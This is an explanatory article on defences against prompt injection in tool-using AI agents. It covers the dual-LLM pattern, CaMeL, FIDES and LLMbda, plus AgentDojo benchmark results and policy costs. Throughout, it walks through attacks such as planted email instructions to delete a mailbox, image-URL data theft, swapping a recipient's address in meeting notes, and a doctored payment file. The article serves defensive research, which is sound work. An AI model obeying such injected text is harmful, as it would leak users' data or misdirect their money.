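# Interpreter-based and dual-model defences against prompt injection, and their practical limits

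## What are dual-model defences, and what are they meant to stop?

Dual-model defences are security designs for AI agents, which are language models that can call tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a file store. They divide an agent's work between two models. A planner model receives only the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads the emails, web pages and files that outsiders may have written; it has no tools and only returns values. Ordinary software connects the two and makes the tool calls. These defences are meant to contain prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows instructions in the data it reads as if the user had written them.

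In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the dual-model arrangement as something programmers could build straight away, since nobody knew how to make a single model immune to prompt injection. Two years later, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, in which the planner model writes a small program and an interpreter, which is conventional software, runs it. CaMeL is considerably more complex than Willison's design but keeps the same division of labour.

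### The ordinary agent loop

Most agents run one model in a loop. The developer's prompt lists the available tools and the text format for requesting each one. When the user asks for something, the model writes a request in that format. The surrounding code detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next prompt, along with the user's message and everything that has happened since. The model processes all of this text and writes either another tool request or a final answer. Willison wrote a working version in a few dozen lines of Python.

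The vulnerability arises when a tool's output is pasted into the model's context. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the sender has included an instruction to delete the whole mailbox. The model calls the mail tool and gets the email back. Its next output depends on everything in its context, so it may be a summary or a well-formed request to the deletion tool. The code runs a deletion request as it would any other request from the model. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights tricks it into misusing its own.

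Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database query. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that he chose the name because both flaws come from joining trusted and untrusted text. Language models do not yet have a dependable way to keep the two apart, as databases do.

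Stealing data is a subtler attack than deleting mail, and often easier. The agent does not need a tool that sends messages. If its answers can include images, injected text can lead the model to write private data into an image's web address. The app displaying the answer then sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

### Why filters and training are not enough

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) sorts existing defences by where they act. Some train or prompt the model to distrust instructions found in data. Some require the user to approve each risky action. Others work on the system around the model, such as filters that scan incoming text for attacks and designs that isolate that text.

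Requiring the user's approval is sound in theory, but it removes much of the reason for having an assistant, and tired people click "OK" without checking. Filters and training can fail because both depend on a model correctly judging which text to obey. A filter makes an attack harder, since the attacker has to fool a second model as well as the first, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail.

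How much harder a defence makes prompt injection depends on the attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences, using methods chosen and tuned for each defence and a large amount of computation. The attacks bypassed all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the twelve were simple prompting techniques. Spotlighting marks untrusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Success rates against these two were as low as 1% with a benchmark's stock attacks, but above 95% for both with an automated search that repeatedly rewrote the injected text and kept the most effective versions. An online contest with over 500 participants also produced hundreds of successful attacks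 on the same two defences.

The twelve defences also include some against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by their figures. The result still weakens any claim based on a fixed list of known attacks. An attacker can try again with almost no effort, so Willison calls a detector that catches 99% of attacks a failure by the standards of application security.

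Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They prefer to assume that the model can be fooled, and to restrict the agent so that once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

### Willison's dual-LLM pattern

Willison's proposal meets that requirement by never letting the same model read untrusted text and have access to tools. The planner model, which he and later papers call the privileged LLM or P-LLM, takes its instructions from the user and may request any tool. The quarantined model, or Q-LLM, processes any content an outsider could have written or altered, and Willison assumes that it may go wrong at any moment. The controller, which is an ordinary program, interacts with the user, runs the tools and passes data between the models.

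The planner model has to direct work on text that it must not read, and Willison's design handles this by passing values by reference. When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner model first instructs the controller to fetch one email and store it as $VAR1. The controller does so without showing the text to the planner model. Next, the planner model requests a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model. The controller replaces the name with the real email, sends that to the quarantined model, stores the answer as $VAR2 and reports to the planner model only that the job is done. Finally, the planner model instructs the controller to show the user a short introduction followed by $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on the screen.

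The planner model has handled only two names. If the email contains the sentence about deleting the mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it has no deletion tool to call, so the damage is limited to a bad summary.

The planner model may see the quarantined model's output in only one case. When the quarantined model sorts text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer exactly matches one of them and pass it to the planner, since a category name cannot contain a new instruction. The controller should never pass on free text, however harmless the task looks. A summary of a malicious email can repeat the malicious instruction, so the system should treat the quarantined model's output with as much suspicion as the email itself.

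Willison described his own solution as "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner model undoes the protection. It also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in text containing malicious instructions bypasses the quarantine. The controller also shows the quarantined model's output to the user, so a manipulated summary could still persuade them to copy private data into an attacker's web page.

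### Control flow and data flow

A more basic gap took two years to come to light. Separating the models protects control flow (which actions run and in what order) but not data flow (which values pass into them). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protected property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may affect which branch runs, but the data cannot add a new path.

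The example that exposed the gap comes from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the notes from the meeting contain both Bob's email address and the name of the document. The planner model can write the whole plan from that request alone:

1. Find the notes from the recent meeting.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address.
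3. Fetch the document of that name from the drive.
4. Send the document to that address.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes in step 2, and the planted line can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Steps 3 and 4 then run as planned, with no calls added or skipped. Nothing suspicious reaches the planner model, and the attacker receives the document. The document's name also comes from the notes, so the attacker could replace that too and choose which file on the drive to receive.

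Whether an attacker can change a value depends largely on where it comes from. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar request, to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The user names the boss, and the plan already includes his address, so a poisoned calendar entry can corrupt the body of the email, perhaps badly, but cannot change who receives it. Bob's address is open to tampering because the user left the agent to look it up, and saving users that work is a large part of an assistant's purpose.

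Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, counts an injection as successful if either the agent issues a call that its plan does not make or the attack corrupts a value that the plan uses. Willison's pattern blocks only the first, a flaw that he acknowledged was new to him. CaMeL and FIDES, another system that Dongol discusses, go further by labelling values and checking a policy before each tool call, so an address taken from untrusted notes can trigger a refusal or a question to the user.

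### AgentDojo and its measures

Most of the evidence about these defences comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces, each with its own tools, data and tasks. Each attack case pairs a user task with one of the attacker goals prepared for it. The attack text sits in places an outsider could plausibly control, such as an incoming email or a web page. Short programs check the simulation's final state to see whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were achieved. *AgentDojo* avoids using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too.

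| Suite | Example of a user task | Tools | User tasks | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs in version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Count today's appointments | 24 | 40 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | 11 | 21 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | 28 | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | Pay a bill stored as a text file | 11 | 16 | 144 | 144 |
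| Total | | 74 | 97 | 629 | 949 |

The first release had 629 pairs, and versions 1.2.1 and 1.2.2 each have 949. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the breakdown for version 1.2.1. All of the growth is in Workspace, where the number of attacker goals has risen from 6 to 14. The original project adopted at least some of the new goals from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark that had added goals involving mass theft of data.

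Papers usually report three figures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task despite an injection. Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which it achieves the attacker's goal. The last two need not add up to 100%, since an agent can fail at both or, as *SecOPD* points out, succeed at both.

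Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested undefended agents on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. They used the benchmark's standard attack, a planted message saying that the attacker's task must come first. Benign utility averaged 59.4% and utility under attack 50.2%, and the attacker succeeded in 16.66% of runs. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because a weak model that follows an injected instruction often fails to complete the attacker's task. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless utility is reasonably high. Xu and colleagues attribute an attack success rate of zero to inaction when the agent completes fewer than 10% of tasks both with and without attacks.

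The benchmark can record a successful attack even when the agent does what the user asked, which matters once success rates get close to zero. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the user wanted to book one hotel and an attacker had planted praise for another hotel among its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel and quoted the reviews to the user. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. It was the only success recorded against the paper's defence on the four suites. Xu and colleagues exclude the 20 pairs in which the attacker's goal is only to put a sentence in the final answer, and compute attack success on the other 929.

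Utility under attack is also a flawed measure, because the injected text sometimes overwrites information that the task needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows this with the bill from the Banking suite. The attack replaces the payment details, so no agent could pay the bill, however well defended.

A larger reservation is that AgentDojo may mostly test one kind of attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with all its policies switched off on an extended version of the benchmark, in which agents call other agents, and attack success still fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Keeping the planner model away from the data was nearly enough on its own, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks mostly try to add an action, as its standard attack openly does. An attack like the one on Bob's address adds no action, so a defence could hold attack success on AgentDojo close to zero and still be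 open to it.

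## How does the interpreter enforce security?

CaMeL blocks the attack on Bob's address by tracking where each value came from. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in the same year, uses similar labels, but its planner model chooses one call at a time in an ordinary agent loop, whereas CaMeL's writes a complete program in advance. FIDES therefore relies on its policies for some protection that CaMeL gets from its structure.

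### The planner model's program

CaMeL's planner model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes the whole program before any tool runs. The program is in a restricted form of Python, a language current models handle well. The interpreter parses the code into a tree of operations and evaluates it one node at a time. Because the interpreter carries out every operation itself, it can record which values went into each result.

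The restricted language has assignments, conditions and simple loops. It lacks arbitrary "while" loops, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out, and programs cannot define functions of their own, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. A program for Bob's request might look like this, with made-up tool names:

```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
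title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, str)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailStr)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Your document", attachment=document)
```

Lines 2 and 3 call the quarantined model like an ordinary function, and the interpreter gives it the notes, a question and the required answer type. The type `EmailStr` accepts only text formatted as an email address, so the quarantined model cannot answer line 3 with a paragraph of instructions. But an attacker's address also has this format, so it passes the check just as Bob's does.

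Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be smaller than the planner model. Willison points out that the quarantined model could run on the user's own computer, so a cloud company supplying the planner model would never see the user's emails or files.

When a program fails, for example because the planner model made a coding mistake, CaMeL gives the planner model an error message and asks for another program. The error message can contain text from the data, so CaMeL censors it first.

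### Labels and the policy check

Each label in CaMeL records the sources of a value and the people who may read it. The sources determine whether the value counts as trusted. Anything from the user is trusted, while a tool's output may be trusted, untrusted or trusted only under certain conditions. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a calendar event's description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did, and its permitted readers depend on whom the organiser invited.

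When the program combines two values, the result keeps the sources of both, and only people who may read both values may read the result. If an email quotes one file that Ann and Bob may read and another that Bob and Carol may read, only Bob may read the email.

Suppose that the user, Bob and Carol can all read the meeting notes, and that the requested document is open only to the user and Bob. The variables in the program then have these labels:

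| Variable | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | User, Bob, Carol |
| `title` | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| `address` | Notes file, quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | Drive, and the sources of `title` | User, Bob |

Other people can edit the notes, so the interpreter labels `address` as untrusted whether the notes give Bob's address or an attacker's.

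Before calling the email tool on the last line, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to the tool's policy, a small Python function that returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. Willison describes a simple email rule that requires the recipient to be trusted. Here the recipient came from the notes, so the policy denies the call. The system can then show the user the address and ask for approval.

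This rule also stops the email when nobody has tampered with the notes. The user has to approve even Bob's real address, and the protection then depends on the user noticing a wrong one. A policy can avoid some of these approval requests by checking who is allowed to read the document. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a policy that refuses to send private data to anyone not authorised to read it. In the example, this policy would allow the document to be sent to Bob, who is already allowed to read it, and block the attacker's address.

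The same policy limits the damage if the attacker changes `title` instead. The program then fetches the wrong file, but it can send that file to Bob only if he is already allowed to read it, so no secret leaks. These protections assume that the reader lists are correct and that someone has written a suitable policy for each tool.

Labels on values do not prevent every leak. Suppose a program emails an attacker the word "rich" if the user's bank balance exceeds some threshold. The word is a harmless constant, but its arrival reveals something about the balance. This is called an implicit flow, because the secret leaks through the choice of branch rather than the content of the message. CaMeL has a strict mode for this, which *PolicySniff* (2026) describes as propagating control dependencies. The interpreter adds the condition's label to everything done inside the branch, so the email carries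 the balance's label and the policy can block it. This method still misses some leaks, including some that involve branches the program does not take.

### FIDES and its planner loop

In CaMeL, the planner model never sees what the tools return, so it cannot revise its program in response. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planner model respond to each result as it arrives, but the surrounding software controls how much of each result the model sees.

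FIDES labels the planner model's whole conversation, which starts as trusted and public. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation. Any part that would make the conversation less trusted or more secret goes into memory under a new variable name, and the planner model sees only the name. The other parts stay visible. In a list of emails, the planner model might see the time of each message but only variable names for the subjects and bodies.

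As in the dual-LLM pattern, the planner model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. FIDES fills in the content and its label just before it checks the policy. The planner model can also query the quarantined model about a variable, and the answer goes into a new variable with its own label. If neither is enough, the planner model can inspect the variable. This reveals the full content but changes the conversation's label, which restricts the calls the agent may make afterwards.

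#### The label ordering and the join rule

FIDES takes its labels from information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. Labels have an order, written ⊑. If *a* ⊑ *b*, data labelled *a* may flow to a place labelled *b*. For example, trusted data may flow into an untrusted document, but untrusted data may not flow into a place reserved for trusted data.

The join of two labels, written *a* ⊔ *b*, is the least restrictive label that respects both. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

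ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*).

Costa and colleagues describe four kinds of label that follow this rule:

| What the label records | Order | Join |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Trusted ⊑ untrusted | Untrusted if either value is |
| Confidentiality | Public ⊑ secret | Secret if either value is |
| Permitted readers | More readers ⊑ fewer readers | People on both lists |
| Possible writers | Fewer writers ⊑ more writers | People on either list |

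FIDES labels data for both integrity and confidentiality. A trusted secret and an untrusted public web page are incomparable because each is more restricted in one respect. Data that combines them is labelled both untrusted and secret.

When a language model produces an answer, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the prompt influenced it, so the answer receives the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. A single untrusted sentence makes the whole answer untrusted, even if the model ignored it. FIDES hides results because otherwise the first untrusted email would make every later decision untrusted.

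#### Which calls are allowed

Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with the tool's policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up from the same group, write a call to tool *f* as

*f*^ℓ [*a*₁^ℓ₁, …, *a*ₙ^ℓₙ].

Here ℓ is the label of the conversation in which the planner model generated the call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments. The call goes ahead only if no label exceeds the maximum that the policy sets for it.

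Kolluri and colleagues consider two policies enough for most practical cases. The trusted-action policy requires the planner model to have chosen the call in a trusted conversation, and it can require particular arguments to be trusted too. The permitted-flow policy applies to tools that send data out, and requires every recipient to be allowed to read the data. A call to one of these tools has to satisfy only one of the two policies, so a call influenced by untrusted text can still send data, but only to people already allowed to read it. A call chosen in a trusted conversation can also send data to others, because the user presumably intended that.

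In the Bob example, FIDES would hide the notes and have the quarantined model extract the address into a variable. The planner model's decision to send the email would still be trusted, since its conversation contains only variable names, but the address would be untrusted, so a trusted-action policy that covers the recipient would block the call. If the planner model inspected the notes first, the whole conversation would become untrusted, and the same policy would block an email to any address the planner model then wrote, including one the user had typed.

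As in CaMeL, the permitted-flow policy would let the document go to Bob's real address but not to the attacker's. Costa and colleagues caution that this policy alone does not prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still make the agent send a message the user never asked for, as long as the recipients are allowed to read its contents.

#### Where FIDES's protection comes from

In CaMeL, keeping the planner model away from the data protects control flow even without policies. FIDES cannot rely on this separation, because its planner model may inspect a variable and read an injected instruction there. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, reviewing the results by hand and excluding cases the benchmark had misjudged. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful injections, while FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

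An ordinary agent with labels and the same kind of policy checks also allowed no attacks. The checks provided the security in this experiment, and hiding the data mainly helped the agent finish more tasks without breaking a policy. A simpler version hid all untrusted results and had no quarantined model or way to inspect a variable. It stopped every attack even without policies, but it could not complete tasks that required reading the hidden text.

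FIDES also lets the planner model learn something about a text without reading it. For example, the planner model can query the quarantined model on whether an email contains a meeting request and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer carries only one bit, so the planner model can inspect it for the same reason that it may see a category name in the dual-LLM pattern. FIDES can record the answer's type in the answer's label, and a policy may then treat a yes or no more leniently than free text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests.

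### What the systems guarantee

#### Control flow

CaMeL's basic guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches run but cannot add new ones. If a program creates a calendar event when an email proposes a meeting, the sender can influence whether the event is created but cannot make the program delete the mailbox.

This guarantee protects less when the program contains more actions. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a banking task that asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planner model had no access to the file's contents, so it wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, and each instruction in the file could then select any action. Two attacks succeeded, although control-flow integrity formally held because every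 branch was in the program.

The guarantee also applies only within a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several CaMeL agents so that one could give tasks to another. When one agent included an untrusted value in its instructions to a second, the second agent's planner model received the value as part of its user's request, so an injected instruction could change the program it wrote.

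#### Data flow

The interpreter protects data flow only as well as its policies allow. Garby and colleagues divided the 144 attack cases in AgentDojo's Banking suite by whether the attack could succeed within a normal program for the user's task. In 97 cases it could not, because the attacker needed a tool call that such a program would never contain. In the other 47, the program already made the kind of call the attacker needed, so corrupting a value could be enough for the attack to succeed.

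In the 47 harder cases, each run three times with the model MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attacks without policies and all 141 with them. Policies may matter more than this small difference suggests, because control-flow integrity does not guarantee security in these cases and AgentDojo's attacks seldom use the route that policies are meant to block.

A CaMeL policy also checks one tool call at a time, so it is hard to write rules that cover a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as requiring human approval before it disconnects a computer, and wrote one unsafe program for each rule. A simplified CaMeL caught only the program that passed an untrusted value to a sensitive tool. Their extension, *CaMeLoT*, caught all seven by examining the whole program before it ran. The team had chosen the rules to go beyond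 what CaMeL can express, so the result illustrates the limit but doesn't show how often it matters.

#### The truth of the answers

Neither kind of protection makes the quarantined model's answers correct. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email leads the quarantined model to write an empty summary, which FIDES still sends to the right person.

A stricter policy could allow only trusted text in the message. This would block the manipulated summary, but also every honest summary of emails from outsiders. Labels record where information came from, so an honest email and a deceptive one from the same source get the same label.

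### Noninterference

Information-flow research has a stricter standard called noninterference. If a program satisfies it, changing only the secret inputs does not change the public outputs. The same idea applies to trust, so changing only the untrusted inputs does not change any result labelled trusted.

FIDES is designed to meet a weaker standard than this, called explicit secrecy, which Costa and colleagues prove it does. If two runs make the same sequence of tool calls, differences in secret data cannot change the public data that the calls write. But a secret may influence which calls the agent makes, so an observer could still learn something from the choice, as with the program that emails the word "rich".

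Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy over full noninterference because they thought the latter would in effect forbid an agent from making any publicly visible call after a call that might have read a secret, which would rule out much useful work. CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and its developers called a formal treatment an important next step.

#### LLMbda

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in LLMbda, a small language they created. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a mathematical model of computation in which programs consist of functions, with operations for working with a language model. A program can send a prompt, receive a reply, clear the conversation, or work in a temporary copy of it and then discard the copy. The reply can contain code, which LLMbda runs.

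In LLMbda, every value and the conversation itself have labels. Sending the model untrusted text makes the conversation untrusted. Any code the model writes in reply runs under the same label, so everything it computes is also untrusted. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, so even a model entirely under an attacker's control cannot remove the label.

A programmer can build a quarantined model from these operations. The program makes a temporary copy of the conversation, clears the copy, sends the untrusted text there and keeps only the labelled answer, so the text never enters the main conversation. CaMeL and FIDES build the separation between the models into their architecture, whereas in LLMbda a program can create it where needed.

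The labels also have to account for actions that a program does not take. Suppose a program adds a message to a public conversation only when some secret is true. If the message is missing, an observer can infer that the secret is false. Labelling the conversation as secret after the message arrives would not prevent this leak, because no message arrives when the secret is false. LLMbda therefore prevents any branch that depends on a secret from writing to a public conversation.

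#### What the theorem says

Language models make noninterference harder to define because their replies are partly random. Two runs can differ even when their inputs are identical, so the theorem compares probabilities of results. Programs can also fail to finish, because they loop forever or a policy check stops them. Garby and colleagues prove a termination-insensitive property, which allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes but nothing else that an observer sees.

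Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the probabilities of each visible result *q* with two different secrets. They may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program does not finish. The theorem guarantees that a single set of probabilities ω exists, adding up to at most 1, such that

μ₀(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every result *q*.

In other words, the two cases could be made identical by letting the program finish more often. A program that can only print "yes" or "no" shows how this works:

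| Example | First secret: yes / no | Second secret: yes / no | Sum of the larger values | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | No |

The program fails to finish 10% of the time in every case. Those unfinished runs can account for the whole difference between the two secrets' distributions in example A, but not in example B, so in B the secret must have influenced the answer itself. Garby and colleagues also show that the gap between the two distributions, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, is at most the average chance of not finishing. In example A both figures are 0.1. If a program always finishes, the two distributions must therefore be identical.

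For the proof, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running each program, which skips any step as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see. This version never uses the secret, so it gives the same probabilities for both secrets. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so its probabilities can serve as ω. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and also wrote the LLMbda interpreter in Lean so that the theorem applies to the software that runs the agent.

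#### Endorsement and its limits

Strict noninterference would block some ordinary requests, such as paying a bill stored in a file, where the user wants untrusted data to determine the payment. LLMbda allows such requests through endorsement, an explicit instruction to treat an untrusted value as trusted. A second theorem shows that secrets stay confidential whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses. However, endorsing a value removes the protection against untrusted data for that value.

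Garby and colleagues tested the approach with Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's Banking suite. Randori's planner model first tests the program in an artificial environment and corrects any mistakes there, so errors caused by real data cannot affect the final version. The planner may include endorsements, but only before it receives any outside data.

With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs without an attack. Across three models, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures came from the same case, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment according to a text file whose contents the attacker has replaced. The program endorsed the file and paid the attacker. Removing endorsement blocked this attack but also reduced completed runs of legitimate tasks from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

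These results weaken the claim that noninterference is too restrictive for useful agents, although they cover only 16 banking tasks and depend on endorsement for some of them. The theorem also relies on developers labelling the data sources correctly and putting a check in front of every sensitive tool. It assumes that the data sources are part of the program, which is true of Randori's simulated bank but not of a real mailbox or payment service.

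## Who writes the security policies, and what do they cost in finished tasks?

A programmer has to write CaMeL's policies by hand, one short Python function for each tool that can change something. Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce the policy for changing a bank password. It allows the call if the new password has a trusted label, and otherwise denies it, giving the reason that the password did not come from the user.

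### Policies for an email and a bank transfer

An email policy in the same style could combine the two rules from the Bob example, one about trusted recipients and one about permitted readers. The function names here are made up:

```python
def email_policy(call):
    if is_trusted(call.recipient):
        return Allowed()
    if may_read(call.recipient, call.contents):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("Private content would go to an untrusted address.")
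```

`is_trusted` checks the sources in a value's label, and `may_read` checks the list of permitted readers. Any address taken from the meeting notes fails `is_trusted`, and only Bob's real address passes `may_read`.

A bank transfer needs a different function. This one follows the rule that Garby and colleagues wrote for Randori, their LLMbda agent:

```python
def transfer_policy(call):
    if not is_trusted(call.recipient):
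        return Denied("The account number is untrusted.")
    if not may_read(call.recipient, [call.amount, call.subject, call.date]):
        return Denied("The payee may not read these details.")
    return Allowed()
```

Here the account number must always come from a trusted source. The reader check guards against a smaller risk, that the program puts private data, such as the user's balance, in the payment reference.

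Neither policy could replace the other. With the email policy, a bank would send money to an account number planted in a file, because the payee is allowed to read everything in an ordinary payment. With the transfer policy, a mail assistant would refuse to send Bob a document he is allowed to read, because his address came from the notes. A hospital might require an allergy check before each prescription, which doesn't depend on where data came from or who may read it.

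Policies for the same tool can differ too. An example email policy in LLMbda requires the subject and body to be trusted but does not check the recipient. That suits an assistant that sends a standard reminder to whoever wrote last, because an attacker cannot change the wording. The email rule that Willison describes checks the recipient and ignores the wording, so each policy would allow some messages that the other blocks.

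Randori's policies for its three payment tools also differ. An immediate transfer requires a trusted recipient but not a trusted amount, so a doctored invoice could raise the sum. Changing a scheduled payment requires both to be trusted. Scheduling a new payment requires only a trusted amount, so the listed policy would accept a recipient from a malicious file. Garby and colleagues deliberately kept these policies simple for a proof of concept, but they show how easily gaps appear when people write rules one tool at a time.

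CaMeL's evaluation on AgentDojo used a separate set of policies for each suite. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for tools with side effects, ranging from five in Banking to ten in Workspace. Another 46 rules set the labels on the output of read-only tools. The total matches the benchmark's 74 tools, so every tool needed some human attention.

A large company may have hundreds of tools. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller of the security company SentinelAI expect this to produce duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. They recommend a dedicated policy language and shared modules, such as a rule that files may be shared only within the company. Shared modules reduce repetition, but someone still has to decide which rules apply to each tool.

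### Tasks that release private data by design

Sometimes one policy per tool is not specific enough. Dongol describes a calendar assistant that tells anyone who emails a meeting request when the user is available. The user set up the assistant to share this information, but the calendar is private, so a policy based on permitted readers would block replies to all outsiders. Noninterference would forbid the assistant altogether, because its replies to strangers depend on private data.

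The usual solution is a release policy, which names the private data that a program may give out. Someone has to write one for each task, because the tool and the recipient do not determine what may be released. Suppose an assistant is allowed to email some private data to a recipient, but also holds a password-reset code from another task. If an injected instruction adds the code to the email, the tool and recipient stay the same, but the policy has to block the call.

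Even a good release policy may let an injection succeed. Instead of sending a real meeting request, an attacker could send an instruction to reveal the user's availability. Dongol does not count this as a leak, since the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. Dongol's formal criterion needs no release policy, because it compares the agent with one that follows the same plan but never obeys injected text.

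### How many tasks the checks prevent

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policy checks off and on in AgentDojo's Banking suite, and compared it with Randori, whose checks are always on. They ran each of the 16 user tasks without attacks and each of the 144 attack pairs three times.

| Agent | Model | Completed without attack, of 48 | Completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
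| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 (75% ± 18.9) | 281 of 432 (65% ± 6.7) | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 (75% ± 20.0) | 274 of 432 (63.4% ± 6.8) | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 (64.6% ± 22.0) | 257 of 432 (59.5% ± 6.2) | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 (66.7% ± 23.4) | 96 of 135 (71.1% ± 7.7) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 (70.8% ± 21.4) | 104 of 144 (72.2% ± 7.4) | 4 of 382 |
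| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 70 of 233 (30% ± 8.1) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 148 of 357 (41.5% ± 7.9) | 0 of 357 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals in percentage points. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs never finished, and the table includes only those that did.

When there was no attack, CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks with its checks on as with them off. Randori did about as well as CaMeL without checks. The intervals in the third column are wide because there were only 16 tasks, and even those for CaMeL with and without checks overlap. The attacked runs are stronger evidence of a drop because their intervals are far apart, although the missing runs could have skewed them.

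The security figures also come from few distinct cases. The informative ones are the 47 attack pairs that could succeed within a normal program. Garby and colleagues calculate that resisting all 47 shows only that the resistance rate is at least 92.4%.

#### Why the checks refuse legitimate tasks

The checks block genuine payments if the account number comes from an untrusted source, just as a trusted-recipient rule blocks an email to Bob's real address. Three of the 16 banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on its contents, for example by paying a bill, and an account number from a file is untrusted. Rewriting the program would not help, because any program that pays the bill must use that number.

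Randori avoids some of these refusals through endorsement, but that explains only part of its lead over CaMeL. Even without endorsement, Randori completed 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 18 for CaMeL with checks. Randori's policies are a less strict subset of CaMeL's, which probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. The experiment therefore does not show that a better-designed language could enforce CaMeL's full policies without reducing the number of finished tasks.

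#### Differences between suites

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared it with *CaMeLoT*, their extension that checks a program before it runs. The table gives CaMeL's results, counting a task as blocked if both systems blocked it or if it passed only under *CaMeLoT*:

| Suite | Tasks | Completed | Blocked by a policy | Allowed but not completed |
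|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 7 | 5 |
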